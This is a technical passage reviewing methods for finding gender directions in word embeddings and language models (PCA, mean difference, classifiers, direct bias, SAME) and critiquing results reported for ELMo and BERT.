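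AllenNLP implements four ways to find a gender direction: PCA on matched pairs, PCA on all the gendered words together, the difference between the female and male means, and a linear classifier. PCA on all the words together may find a direction that has nothing to do with gender, because words such as "queen", "sister", "king" and "brother" may vary more in other ways. This is the weakness in the fourth row of the centering table.

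The mean difference is the simplest:

v = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − mᵢ)

The gender direction can be computed as the mean of the female vectors minus the mean of the male vectors. This doesn't require matched pairs or equal numbers of words. Its sign is fixed, and there is no choice to make about centering. In the three-pair example, the result is (2.0, 0.0), which lies exactly on the gender axis.

The mean difference and midpoint-centered PCA agree when the consistent difference between female and male terms is large compared with the variation between pairs. If the differences are (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, 0), the mean is (1, 0), but the first principal component is (0, 1), which explains 86% of the variance. This happens even with correct centering because PCA uses squared values, which are much larger in the second coordinate and don't cancel as 3 and −3 do in the mean.

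An unusual pair can distort both the mean difference and the PCA direction. If the differences are (2, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 9), the mean is 56° from the gender axis and the PCA direction is 76° from it. Scaling each difference to length 1 first reduces these angles to 24° and 11°, which makes PCA the more accurate method. Scaling is worthwhile when one pair has a much longer difference than the others.

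A linear classifier instead separates the female vectors from the male ones. Van der Wal and colleagues used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap on either side. The gender direction is perpendicular to that boundary. They trained the classifier on 18 words, leaving out "guy" and "gal" because the results were better without them. They suspected this was because the two words are infrequent.

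Linear discriminant analysis, another classifier, separates the genders along a direction that can differ from the mean difference. This direction is S⁻¹(f̄ − m̄), where f̄ and m̄ are the two means and S describes how the coordinates vary together within each gender. Suppose the difference between the means is (2, 0), both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their correlation within each gender is 0.9. The classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.74, −0.67), which is 42° from the mean difference.

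The classifier uses the second coordinate to cancel variation in the first that is unrelated to gender, which makes it better at sorting gendered words that follow the same pattern. Its scores for occupations can be misleading, because an occupation with a high second coordinate gets a more male score even if that coordinate is unrelated to gender.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the two groups are well separated along the line between their means. In the second, they overlap heavily on that line, but a linear classifier can still separate them fairly well. If the gendered words fall into the second case, a single score along the mean difference will not describe them well. A classifier may separate them, but only its accuracy on words it was not trained on is informative.

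### Recent comparisons on language models

Most recent comparisons of these estimators come from research on steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal vectors as it generates text. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) tested four ways of finding such a vector in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They measured how often the model chose the intended answer to multiple-choice questions on seven kinds of behavior, including refusing harmful requests and accepting correction.

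| Method | Average accuracy over seven behaviors | Refusal | Accepting correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Linear classifier | 57% | 80% | 82% |
| PCA on differences | 53% | 64% | 68% |
| PCA on all vectors | 53% | 66% | 62% |

The mean difference ranked first on all seven behaviors. When the model wrote free-form answers, the mean difference had the largest effect on four behaviors and the classifier on the other three.

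Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the vector v that minimizes the average squared distance between fᵢ and mᵢ + v. This is a property of means, so it holds for any set of pairs. It makes the mean difference a good choice for moving one group of vectors onto another, but it does not show that the mean difference represents gender or any other concept better than the alternatives.

Im and Li's results are weaker evidence against the 2016 method than they first appear. They remark that PCA on differences finds no direction when all the differences are identical, because there is no variance among them. That is true only if the software subtracts the mean of the differences. When each pair is centered on its midpoint instead, PCA recovers the direction of identical differences exactly. In a plot of the vectors for accepting correction, Im and Li found that the difference between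 the two groups was almost perpendicular to the PCA direction, much as in the three-pair example.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared the mean difference with PCA for another property, whether a computer program is correct. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and varied the prompt, the token position and the source of the examples. The best prompt and position differed between the two sets of programming tasks, but the mean difference did better than PCA on both.

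Their PCA also subtracts the mean of the differences, but in one test on pairs of correct and incorrect programs, it still picked the correct one 81.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the mean difference. Centering removes only the average difference, so PCA can still find the property if some pairs differ in correctness much more than others. PCA would have less of this variation to use if all the gender pairs expressed gender about equally strongly.

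Neither comparison tests midpoint-centered PCA, so the case for replacing it with the mean difference is incomplete. The mean difference is still a sensible first choice because it is simpler and avoids the centering error. A researcher can compute both directions and report the cosine between them. A value near 1 means the choice matters little, while a low value is a reason to check for an unusual pair, a very large coordinate or a centering mistake.

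### Testing the direction on new words

With ten pairs, the researcher can leave one out, compute the direction from the other nine, and check whether the female word in the omitted pair scores higher than the male word. Repeating this for every pair gives ten tests. A direction unrelated to gender would pass each test about half the time, so eight or nine successes are much more convincing than six.

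If the cosines between the ten directions are all above 0.95, no single pair determines the result. If leaving out "Mary" and "John" changes the direction sharply, the names probably contribute something the other pairs do not.

A direction that passes these tests may still fail on other kinds of words. Ribeiro and colleagues made pairs of programs that differed only in one deliberate error, much as gender templates produce sentences that differ only in a gendered term. They expected these pairs to give a better direction. On one set of tasks, using that direction identified the correct program in 83.3% of new pairs of the same type. When they used it to select the correct program from four independent attempts at a task, accuracy was 19.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A direction computed from ordinary correct and incorrect programs reached 56.7%.

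Part of the failure came from choosing the layer that worked best on the artificial pairs. Choosing the layer that worked best on the real tasks instead raised the accuracy to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. On the other set of tasks, the artificial pairs did almost as well as ordinary programs (47.6% versus 52.8%), so clean pairs do not always produce a poor direction.

For gender, the held-out words should therefore include types of word that were not used to define the direction. A direction computed from kinship terms should also separate "she" from "he", female from male first names, and "waitress" from "waiter". If it works only for kinship terms, it may reflect something particular to families, and scores for "nurse" or "plumber" would be hard to interpret. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) uses a further criterion for gender vectors, the correlation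 between projections onto the vector and gender disparities in the model's output.

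## Scoring occupations and social roles

Once a gender direction g separates new female words from new male ones, a researcher can use it to score words whose meaning doesn't involve gender, such as "nurse", "plumber" or "leader". If p_f is a word's projection score in the female version of a sentence and p_m is its score in the male version, then

swap effect = p_f − p_m

average score = (p_f + p_m) / 2

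Here is an example with invented scores:

| Occupation | After "she" | After "he" | Swap effect | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | +1.4 | +0.6 | 0.8 | +1.0 |
| plumber | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.8 | −0.9 |

The swap effects of 0.8 are correct responses to the stated gender. The two words' average scores differ by 1.9, even though both words appear in the same frame with the same pronouns. This gap may reflect gender bias, but it could also reflect how many women and men hold the two jobs, or a property other than gender that affects g.

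Swap effects can differ between occupations too. If "plumber" had a swap effect of 0.2, its vector would change much less with the pronoun than the vector for "nurse" does. That could mean the model represents a plumber as male even when the pronoun is female, but it could also mean the model splits one of the words into several tokens. A control word such as "visitor" shows how large a swap effect to expect.

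The same calculation works for social roles. It is safest to compare "leader" with another role in the same frame, such as "caregiver".

A score also has to contrast the two genders. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) measured how close 62 UK occupations were to female words and to male words in static vectors. The two measures correlated at 0.70, so occupations close to female words tended to be close to male words too.

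### Where to put zero

In the example, "plumber" scores −0.5 after "she". That score counts as male only if zero is the right dividing line, but a shared offset or the wording of the frame can shift every score up or down.

*Is She Even Relevant?* trained a Dutch BERT model on 508 books and used a linear classifier to find a gender direction. It then scored professions along this direction in 5,148 sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" (she is a plumber). It treated the sign of each score as the model's gender prediction and counted the prediction as correct if it matched the gender of the sentence's subject. Predictions were far more accurate for stereotypical pairings of gender and profession than for counter-stereotypical ones. The model predicted male for job titles without a female ending, even when the subject was a woman.

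A linear classifier has both a direction and an intercept b, so its boundary is where the projection onto that direction equals −b. The score in the Dutch study leaves out the intercept, so its dividing line is at zero regardless of where the classifier's boundary is.

On the invented scores, the sign test is right for "nurse" after "she" and "plumber" after "he" and wrong for the other two pairings. Its accuracy is therefore 100% on stereotypical pairings and 0% on the others. A model whose scores did not depend on the pronoun, with "nurse" always at +1.0 and "plumber" always at −0.9, would get the same result. The test therefore cannot distinguish such a model from one that responds to the pronoun but also strongly associates each occupation with one gender.

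Instead of zero, a score could be compared with the average across all occupations, the average for "person", or the classifier's boundary. Suppose these are −0.2, −0.7 and −0.6, respectively.

| Dividing line | "plumber" after "she" (−0.5) | "plumber" after "he" (−1.3) | "nurse" after "he" (+0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | male | male | female |
| Mean of all occupations (−0.2) | male | male | female |
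| Classifier's boundary (−0.6) | female | male | female |
| "person" (−0.7) | female | male | female |

Each alternative zero point has a weakness. A neutral word such as "person", which An and colleagues use as a baseline, may lean male, and using it as zero would hide that lean. The mean of all occupations depends on the list, so adding ten construction jobs would make "plumber" look less male. The classifier's boundary comes from words such as "mother" and "father", and the midpoint for those words may not be the midpoint for occupations.

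The researcher can also compare "plumber" with the neutral word "person" in the same version of the sentence. If "person" scores −0.3 after "she", then "plumber", at −0.1, is on the female side of the dividing line in the table but 0.2 closer to the male end than "person". Its position relative to the dividing line reflects the gender of the person in the sentence, and the 0.2 difference reflects what the occupation adds.

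No single line classifies all four scores correctly, because it would have to lie between −1.3 and −0.5 for "plumber" and between +0.6 and +1.4 for "nurse". Moving the line changes which sentences the test misclassifies. When two occupations have the same swap effect, one line can work for both only if their average scores differ by less than that effect.

The two Dutch findings therefore differ in strength. A misplaced line could produce a general tendency to classify job titles as male, but it would not by itself make stereotypical pairings more accurate if the list contains about as many female-dominated as male-dominated jobs.

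Labor figures offer another way to check the zero point. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) measured whether each occupation in the Google News vectors was closer to the average female vector or the average male one, and plotted this against women's share of each job in the US. The fitted line passed through the origin, so jobs with equal numbers of women and men scored about zero. This supports using zero as the neutral point for their measure in those static vectors, but each layer of a contextual model needs its own check.

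The swap effect of 0.8 and the gap of 1.9 between "nurse" and "plumber" are the same wherever the line is.

### The chance level of direct bias

Because direct bias averages absolute cosines, which cannot cancel, even a random direction gives a value above zero. For a random direction in d dimensions, the cosine with any fixed vector has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, and its distribution is close to a normal curve. The mean absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected direct bias with c = 1 is

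√(2/(πd))

| Dimensions | Direct bias expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.046 |
| 768 | 0.029 |
| 1,024 | 0.025 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 |

The 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 300 dimensions is about 1.7 times the chance level. Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019) later reported 0.03 for ELMo, which is about 1.2 times the chance level in 1,024 dimensions. The first value is 2.7 times the second, but only 1.4 times as large when each is divided by its chance level. Raw values from models with different numbers of dimensions are therefore not directly comparable.

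Dividing by the chance level is only a rough correction for contextual embeddings, whose vectors often point in similar directions. If all the occupation vectors were nearly parallel, a given random direction would have about the same cosine with each of them. The average over many random directions would still match the chance level, but about one direction in nine would give more than twice that value. A better baseline uses directions computed from pairs of neutral words in the same model, as with explained variance.

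### Formal criticism and the SAME score

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, set two requirements for a bias score. Its highest and lowest possible values should not depend on the gendered words, and it should indicate no bias only when every neutral word is equally similar to the female and male terms. Direct bias meets the first requirement because its possible values always range from 0 to 1. This does not solve the problem of chance levels, because random directions can give different values on two scales with the same range.

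Direct bias fails the second requirement. In an example constructed like the researchers' proof, the female vectors are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their male partners are (−1, −2) and (−1, 2). The pairs differ most in the second coordinate, so the first principal component is (0, 1). Direct bias is therefore 1 for a word at (0, 1), which is equally similar on average to the female and male terms, and 0 for a word at (1, 0), which is clearly closer to the female terms.

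A milder version of this problem occurred in BERT. Schröder and colleagues computed the difference vectors of 25 gender pairs and found that most had little in common. The first component mainly reflected two pairs that were unlike all the others, and it represented the remaining pairs better when those two were removed. Comparing each pair's difference vector with the final direction would reveal such outliers.

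In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, the same group proposed a score called SAME (Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings). It scales the gendered words' vectors to length 1, then uses their mean difference instead of the principal component. A word's score is its cosine with that difference, and a list's score is the mean absolute value of its words' scores.

The paper also divides bias into skew and stereotype. Skew is the mean of the signed scores and shows whether occupations as a whole lean female or male. Stereotype is the standard deviation of those scores and shows how much occupations differ from one another. With average scores of +1.0 for "nurse" and −0.9 for "plumber", the skew is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.95. Moving the zero point changes the skew but not the standard deviation. The paper's printed formula for stereotype divides by the number of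 words outside the square root instead of inside it, which makes the result smaller for longer lists. The ordinary standard deviation is therefore better for comparing lists of different lengths.

To test the scores, the researchers trained 330 copies of BERT on sentences in which they controlled how often each of 258 occupations appeared with male pronouns. They checked how well each score matched those proportions. The mean R², the share of variation that two measures have in common, was about 0.4 for SAME and about 0.1 for direct bias. The models' predictions of hidden pronouns matched the proportions much better than either score.

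The researchers attribute the difference between SAME and direct bias to PCA. The PCA direction was on average 11° from the mean difference in models where the two scores did about equally well, and 18° in models where direct bias did clearly worse. Another possible reason is that direct bias discards the sign, since a misplaced zero distorts absolute values but doesn't change the correlation of signed scores. The experiment supports using signed scores and the mean difference, but it doesn't separate their benefits.

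Low direct bias also doesn't rule out other gender associations. In static vectors, *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* found that removing the first component eliminated most direct bias. The vectors still showed gender associations on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks whether one group of words is closer to male terms and another to female terms.

### Labor figures and stereotypes

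Researchers interpret differences between occupations' scores by comparing the scores with outside data. Van der Wal and colleagues used US labor figures for 54 occupations. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) found that, in static vectors, a profession's projection onto a gender axis correlates strongly with women's share of its workforce. Correlation needs no zero point, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. However, the list should include mixed jobs, because strongly female and strongly male ones alone can produce a high correlation.

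Garg and colleagues converted women's share of each job, p, to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero when p is 50%. Log odds magnify differences near 0% and 100%. The gap between 0.7% and 3.3% becomes 1.58, while the equal gap between 48.7% and 51.3% becomes only 0.10. The labor figures explained 46% of the variation in the occupations' scores in the Google News vectors.

The remaining variation could be noise or stereotype. For occupations with both kinds of data, Garg and colleagues compared the labor figures with the crowd ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected. The ratings alone explained 66% of the variation in scores, and the labor figures alone 41%. With both in one regression, only the ratings remained a significant predictor (p < 0.00001, compared with p > 0.2 for the labor figures).

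They also used the labor figures to predict the scores and the ratings separately, and found a correlation of 0.65 between the residuals. Jobs that the vectors placed further towards the female end than the labor figures predicted were usually also rated as more female than predicted. This is good evidence that the vectors contain stereotypes beyond the gender composition of jobs, but it doesn't show that the workforce has no influence. The labor figures were for 2015 but the news text covered a longer period, which would weaken the labor figures as a predictor and make the ratings look relatively stronger.

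A regression on projection scores also cannot detect whether a model exaggerates every gender difference by the same factor. Doubling all the scores would double the fitted slope and leave the correlation unchanged, but the scores have no natural unit, so there is no correct slope to compare with. The regression can still show that "nurse" leans further female than other jobs with a similar share of women.

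Generated text avoids this limitation because the share of female characters is a percentage, like the share of female workers. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked versions of the open model OLMo 3 to write about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender. Women made up a larger share of the characters than of US workers in the same jobs, except in the most male-dominated ones. Later training raised the odds of a female character to 3.14 times the base model's by the last stage. Differences between jobs persisted. Compared with an artist, the odds were 8.21 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. The overall skew toward one gender can therefore change separately from the stereotyping of particular jobs, and a mean close to zero doesn't imply that a model treats occupations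 equally.

Gadhia and colleagues use labor figures as a reference point, not a target. Even if a model accurately reproduces the gender ratios in the workforce, that doesn't justify treating a particular plumber as a man. A study should therefore state whether it counts any difference between occupations as bias or only a difference larger than the one in the labor figures.

Roles such as "leader" usually have no matching labor figures, so researchers need human ratings. Garg and colleagues used ratings of gender stereotypes for 230 adjectives, collected in 1977 and 1990. The ratings correlated significantly with scores in vectors trained on text from the same decades. Researchers can use ratings to check whether a score matches a stereotype, but not whether the stereotype is accurate.

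### Intervals, permutation tests and many layers

Treating sentence pairs that share a frame as independent makes results look too certain. Suppose the gap between "nurse" and "plumber" is 2.5, 2.1, 1.7 and 1.3 in four frames, with the same value for all ten gender pairs within each frame. The mean is 1.9. Treating the results as 40 independent observations gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.76 to 2.04, while treating each frame as one observation gives an interval of about 1.08 to 2.72.

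The choice of occupations adds uncertainty to a conclusion about female-dominated and male-dominated jobs in general. A bootstrap can account for the choice of both frames and occupations. The researcher draws frames at random with replacement, does the same for occupations within each group, and recomputes the difference between the groups. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling the gender pairs and recomputing g each time also accounts for uncertainty in the direction. Garg and colleagues resample only the occupations or adjectives for their intervals. Four frames are too few for a reliable bootstrap, because one draw in 64 would consist of a single frame repeated four times.

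A permutation test checks whether a difference between two groups could be due to chance. The researcher averages each occupation's scores over all the frames and gender pairs, then shuffles the "mostly women" and "mostly men" labels among the occupations. The p-value is the share of arrangements that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Seven occupations in each group allow 3,432 arrangements, so complete separation in the expected direction gives a p-value of about 0.0003. With three in each group there are only 20 arrangements, so the p-value cannot be below 0.05.

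WEAT uses a similar permutation test and calculates an effect size by dividing the difference between the two group means by the standard deviation of all the scores. A larger bias can have a smaller effect size. If one group scores 0.2 and 0.2 and the other −0.2 and −0.2, the effect size is 2, the maximum. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.4 against −0.4 and −2.0, the difference between the means is six times as large, but the effect size falls to 1.66. Schröder and colleagues found a similar reversal in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where a more clearly separated set of jobs had the lower effect size. Studies should therefore report the difference in projection scores along with the effect size.

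Testing many layers raises the chance of a false positive. With 13 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 49%. Layers are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but reporting only the most striking layer's uncorrected p-value is still misleading. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which An and colleagues use for their tests of individual occupations, compares the smallest of the 13 p-values with 0.05/13, the next with 0.05/12, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Gadhia and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. In one of their comparisons, it raised a p-value from 0.039 to 0.065, so the result was no longer significant.

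A permutation test can also account for the similarity between layers. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same new labels in every layer and records the largest standardized difference across layers. The largest observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of these values. Standardizing is necessary because vectors are much longer in some layers than in others.

### Reading a plot of two components

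Researchers often plot occupation vectors on the first two principal components, as Zhao and colleagues did for ELMo. Each dot is one occurrence of an occupation, with its projection onto the first component on the horizontal axis and onto the second on the vertical axis. Suppose the dots for female contexts lie to the right of those for male contexts, and "nurse" lies above "plumber" in both. The horizontal distance between the two "nurse" dots is the swap effect for "nurse" along the first component. The vertical distance between "nurse" and "plumber" is a difference between occupations along the second.

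Researchers choose the labels for principal components, so a label such as "occupational gender" is an interpretation. This label needs particular care if the PCA used differences between an occupation's vectors in the two versions of a sentence. Those vectors can be written as a + s/2 and a − s/2, where a is their average and s is their difference. Subtracting them leaves s and removes a, which contains any gender lean that the occupation has in both versions. The second component therefore describes how the effect of the swap varies, and it isn't chosen to separate female-dominated from male-dominated jobs.

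Such jobs may still separate along the second component when the researcher plots their full vectors. But nurses and plumbers also differ in their workplaces, tools and training, and any of these could explain the separation. If the plot has few words, the separation could also be due to chance. A random ordering of three female-dominated and three male-dominated jobs separates the two groups completely one time in ten. Before saying the component represents gender, the researcher should check that it also separates new gendered words and a longer list of occupations.

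Distances in the plot can mislead as well. If the two plotted components explain 40% of the variance, dots that overlap may be far apart along the components that explain the other 60%. Plotting software often stretches each axis to fill the page, so a component that explains 5% of the variance can look as important as one that explains 35%.

Plotting the swap effect against the average score avoids the problem of naming components, because the researcher defines both axes in advance. In the invented example, "nurse" would be at (0.8, 1.0) and "plumber" at (0.8, −0.9). The two words have the same swap effect, but their average scores differ by 1.9.

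## Results in ELMo and BERT-style models

In 2019, two teams ran gender-swapped sentences through ELMo and applied PCA to the differences between the resulting word vectors. Zhao and colleagues found two leading components, while Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, found one. The teams subtracted the vectors of different words, which makes their disagreement instructive even though ELMo is now mainly of historical interest.

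### One component or two

Zhao and colleagues first counted pronouns in the news text used to train ELMo and found 5.3 million occurrences of "he", "his" and "him" and 1.6 million of "she" and "her". Female pronouns made up 16% of the pronouns occurring with stereotypically male occupations and 31% of those occurring with stereotypically female ones, so even the stereotypically female occupations appeared mostly with male pronouns. A model trained on this text could associate nearly every occupation with men and still rank occupations by stereotype.

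For the PCA, the team subtracted the occupation words' vectors within each of their 400 sentence pairs. They then plotted a few occupations from sentences such as "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", using both the "she" and "he" versions. The first component separated the two versions. The second separated cashier and nurse from lawyer and developer, and the researchers interpreted it as the gender of the occupation itself.

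It is not obvious why PCA should find such a component, since the subtraction removes any association that an occupation has in both versions.

ELMo's design may explain the two principal components, though neither team tested this. Each ELMo vector has two halves, produced by a left-to-right model and a right-to-left model. A pronoun before the occupation can change only the left-to-right half of the occupation's vector, and a pronoun after it can change only the other half. The differences caused by swapping the pronoun's gender in these two kinds of sentence are therefore at right angles, whatever ELMo has learned about occupations. Suppose the pronoun came after the occupation in 240 of the 400 sentences and before it in 160, and swapping its gender had a constant effect of the same size in each case. Two components would then explain 60% and 40% of the variance.

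This explanation would also fit the plot. In the example sentence, the pronoun comes after "secretary", so the left-to-right half of that word's vector is identical in both versions. One component would separate the two versions, and the other would give them the same score. The second would still be a gender direction, because it would separate occupations that follow "she" from those that follow "he". If "nurse" scored towards its female end without any earlier pronoun, the score would reflect a real association. The researchers' label could therefore be right, but a few plotted words are little evidence for it. Running a separate PCA on each half of the vectors would test the explanation.

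Another possibility is that "she" changes the vector for "lawyer" more than the vector for "nurse" because it is less expected there. The second component would then describe how much the pronoun changes each occupation's vector.

Basta and colleagues instead subtracted the vectors of the gendered words. They swapped words such as "she" and "he" in sentences sampled from a news collection of about 10 million words. In ELMo, replacing a word changes both halves of its own vector, so we would expect a single leading component. The researchers found one for the gendered words but not for random words.

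The first component stood out less than in word2vec, which Basta and colleagues took as a possible sign of lower bias. However, explained variance measures how consistent the differences are, not how biased the model is. The surrounding sentences add variation that static vectors don't have, which lowers the first component's share even if the bias is the same.

Searching for stated gender and stereotype with separate labels is a more direct way to tell them apart than guessing what a component means from a plot. Limisiewicz and Mareček do this in *Don't Forget About Pronouns* with probes, small models trained to extract particular information from vectors. They identify components for factual gender and for the gender bias of profession names, then filter out the bias while trying to keep the factual information.

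### Recovering gender from an occupation word

Zhao and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify a person's gender from the ELMo vector of the occupation word. In "the engineer went back to her home", for example, the correct label for "engineer" is female. They used 539 examples for training and 62 for testing, and added a gender-swapped copy of each. The classifier correctly labeled 95.1% of the male cases and 80.6% of the female ones.

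Gender therefore does spread from a pronoun to the vector of an occupation word. The difference between the two figures is less certain. They correspond to 59 and 50 correct answers on 62 sentences. Treating the sentences as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 26 percentage points for the difference.

The researchers concluded that ELMo represents male information more accurately, but a two-way classifier can also be more accurate for men simply because it predicts "male" more often. On these counts, it predicted "male" 71 times out of 124. Shifting its boundary to predict "female" more often would raise the female accuracy and lower the male accuracy. Most of the female sentences were also probably edited versions of sentences about men, so any swapping errors would mainly reduce the female accuracy.

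### Why ELMo looked both less and more biased than word2vec

Basta and colleagues compared ELMo with static vectors on four measures. Three came from *Lipstick on a Pig*, a 2019 study in which Gonen and Goldberg used them to find gender information that remained in static vectors after debiasing.

| Measure | ELMo | Static vectors | Debiased static vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bias of professions | 0.03 | 0.08 | – |
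| Clustering accuracy | 70.1% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classification accuracy | 85.6% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Neighbor correlation | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The paper's text gives the two static classification figures in the opposite order. This is probably a mistake, since debiasing should not make gender easier to classify.

For clustering, the researchers took 500 female-associated words, such as "bridal" and "diet", and 500 male-associated words, such as "cigar" and "teammates". An algorithm divided their vectors into two groups without seeing the labels, and the accuracy is the share of words placed in the matching group. For classification, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words from a longer list and tested it on 4,000 others. For the neighbor test, they found the professions closest to each profession, calculated the share that were stereotypically female or male, and correlated that share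 with the profession's own bias score. They repeated all three tests ten times with different sentences, and the neighbor correlation ranged from 0.80 to 0.96.

ELMo is less biased than static vectors by the first three measures but more biased by the last. To see how this can happen, suppose each word has two coordinates. The first is 1 for female-associated words and −1 for male-associated ones. The second, which is unrelated to gender, is 10 for half the words in each group and −10 for the rest.

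Every word then has an absolute cosine of only about 0.10 with the gender direction, so direct bias is low. Clustering splits the words by the larger second coordinate, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. A classifier can still label every word correctly from the first coordinate, and each word's closest neighbors all share its gender association. The gender component is small compared with the rest of the vector but perfectly consistent. Contextual embeddings may be similar, since they also contain information about the sentence.

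The word lists also make ELMo look less biased by comparison. Gonen and Goldberg chose the words with the most extreme projections onto the direction between "he" and "she" in static vectors. Some of these words may have much weaker gender associations in ELMo, and the lists omit words with strong associations only in ELMo.

The neighbor correlation may make ELMo look more biased than it is. ELMo builds its starting vectors from a word's letters, so job titles with the same ending, such as "-man" or "-ess", may be close together partly because of their spelling.

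Whether ELMo shows more or less direct bias than word2vec, relative to chance, depends on the number of dimensions in ELMo's vectors. ELMo produces three vectors of 1,024 numbers for each word, and researchers can use one, average them or join them into a single vector of 3,072 numbers. The paper does not state which it used. With 1,024 dimensions, ELMo's score of 0.03 is about 1.2 times the chance level (1.0 to 1.4 times, allowing for rounding), compared with 1.7 times for word2vec. With 3,072 dimensions, the chance level falls to 0.014 and ELMo's score is about 2.1 times chance, so ELMo would look more biased than word2vec.

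Even these ratios depend on the assumption that vectors point evenly in all directions, which Ethayarajh found to be untrue of ELMo. According to the abstract, contextual embeddings are less biased than static ones. The figures support only the more cautious claim in the conclusion, that the results don't settle whether contextual embeddings increase or reduce bias.

### A gender direction for each layer of BERT

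*Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* applied the method to a twelve-layer model in 2020. The researchers put 11 gender pairs into two sentences, one with all the female terms and one with all the male terms. Nine of the pairs came from the 2016 study, and the others were queen–king and aunt–uncle. In each layer, they subtracted one sentence's vectors from the other's, position by position, and ran PCA on the differences.

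Putting the terms in one sentence ensures that the context clearly indicates one gender. However, every direction then depends on that one unusual sentence, and without a second sentence for comparison, we can't tell how much the directions would change.

The PCA also includes the differences for neutral words in the sentence. These are zero in the starting vectors because context has not yet affected them. The zeros happen to give some protection against the centering error, because the gendered words still differ from the neutral ones along the gender direction even if the software subtracts the mean of the differences.

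To test the directions, the researchers measured what they call gender separability. They projected 222 female and 222 male words onto a direction and chose the cutoff that best separated them. They then used this cutoff to classify 404 other female words and 595 other male words. The first component did well in every layer, and the second did about as well in the middle layers.

The researchers also compared each layer's principal components with the gender direction in the starting vectors. The first component remained similar to this direction in later layers, which is possible because each BERT layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The second component became more similar to this direction in the middle layers. The researchers concluded that the second component adds little new information and that one direction per layer is enough.

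That conclusion does not quite follow, because the original gender direction can be split between two components. For example, if it has a cosine of 0.7 with a middle layer's first component and 0.6 with its second, the first accounts for 49% of the original direction's squared length and the second for 36%. Removing only the first would then leave much of the original direction in place, even though the second contains nothing new.

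Newer evidence also suggests that the layer matters. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used 396,347 biographies to study versions of BERT, RoBERTa and JINA Embeddings, a newer model used for document search. They measured how easily a classifier learns to identify gender from each layer, rather than finding a gender direction. The classifier predicts the labels for one block of biographies, then trains on that block before moving to the next. If gender is easy to extract, its predictions become accurate after only a few blocks.

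In every model, gender became harder to extract over most of the layers but was easiest to extract in the last one. Just before it became easier again, it was harder to extract than from the same architecture with random weights. Testing only the last layer may therefore reveal much more gender information than testing a slightly earlier one.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count a layer as biased if gender is much easier to extract from it than from the same layer with random weights. This definition is too broad for measuring stereotypes, because gender should be easy to recover from any accurate representation of a biography that contains "she". Their result therefore reflects stated gender at least as much as associations between gender and occupations.

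### Removing the directions from BERT

*Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* also tested the effect of removing the gender directions. The researchers removed the gender direction from the starting vectors, fed the result into the first layer, found and removed a new direction there, and repeated this through layer 12. The order matters because later layers could otherwise rebuild gender information from what earlier layers passed on.

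They then trained small networks to predict the intensity of emotions in tweets from BERT's classification token, and tested them on template sentences, such as "[PERSON] feels angry", that differed only in the person's gender. Each emotion had 385 pairs of female and male scores. The table shows how often each gender's score was higher, excluding ties.

| Emotion | Layer 11, original | Layer 11, directions removed | Layer 12, original | Layer 12, directions removed |
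|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 310 female, 74 male | 199 female, 177 male | 92 female, 291 male | 197 female, 177 male |
| Fear | 223 female, 160 male | 159 female, 212 male | 177 female, 204 male | 175 female, 199 male |
| Sadness | 281 female, 99 male | 210 female, 169 male | 339 female, 44 male | 243 female, 128 male |
| Anger | 31 female, 352 male | 145 female, 225 male | 18 female, 366 male | 161 female, 212 male |

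Removing the directions made most of the results more balanced. For anger in layer 12, the male score was higher in 95% of pairs before the removal and 55% after. The average gaps, calculated separately for pairs with a higher female score and pairs with a higher male score, fell in 26 of 32 cases and rose in the other six. Accuracy on the tweets hardly changed. For joy in layer 12, the correlation between predicted and actual intensity fell from 0.666 to 0.660.

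In the original results for joy, female scores are mostly higher in layer 11, but male scores are mostly higher in layer 12. Which gender scores higher in BERT therefore depends on the layer, the task and perhaps the random starting weights of the small network trained on top.

The experiment also lacks a control that removes an unrelated direction from each layer in the same way. Any large change to all of BERT's layers might reduce small differences between similar sentences. There is some evidence that the removal was selective, because classifiers became much worse at identifying the gender of words such as "actress" and "papa" while the emotion predictions stayed about as accurate.

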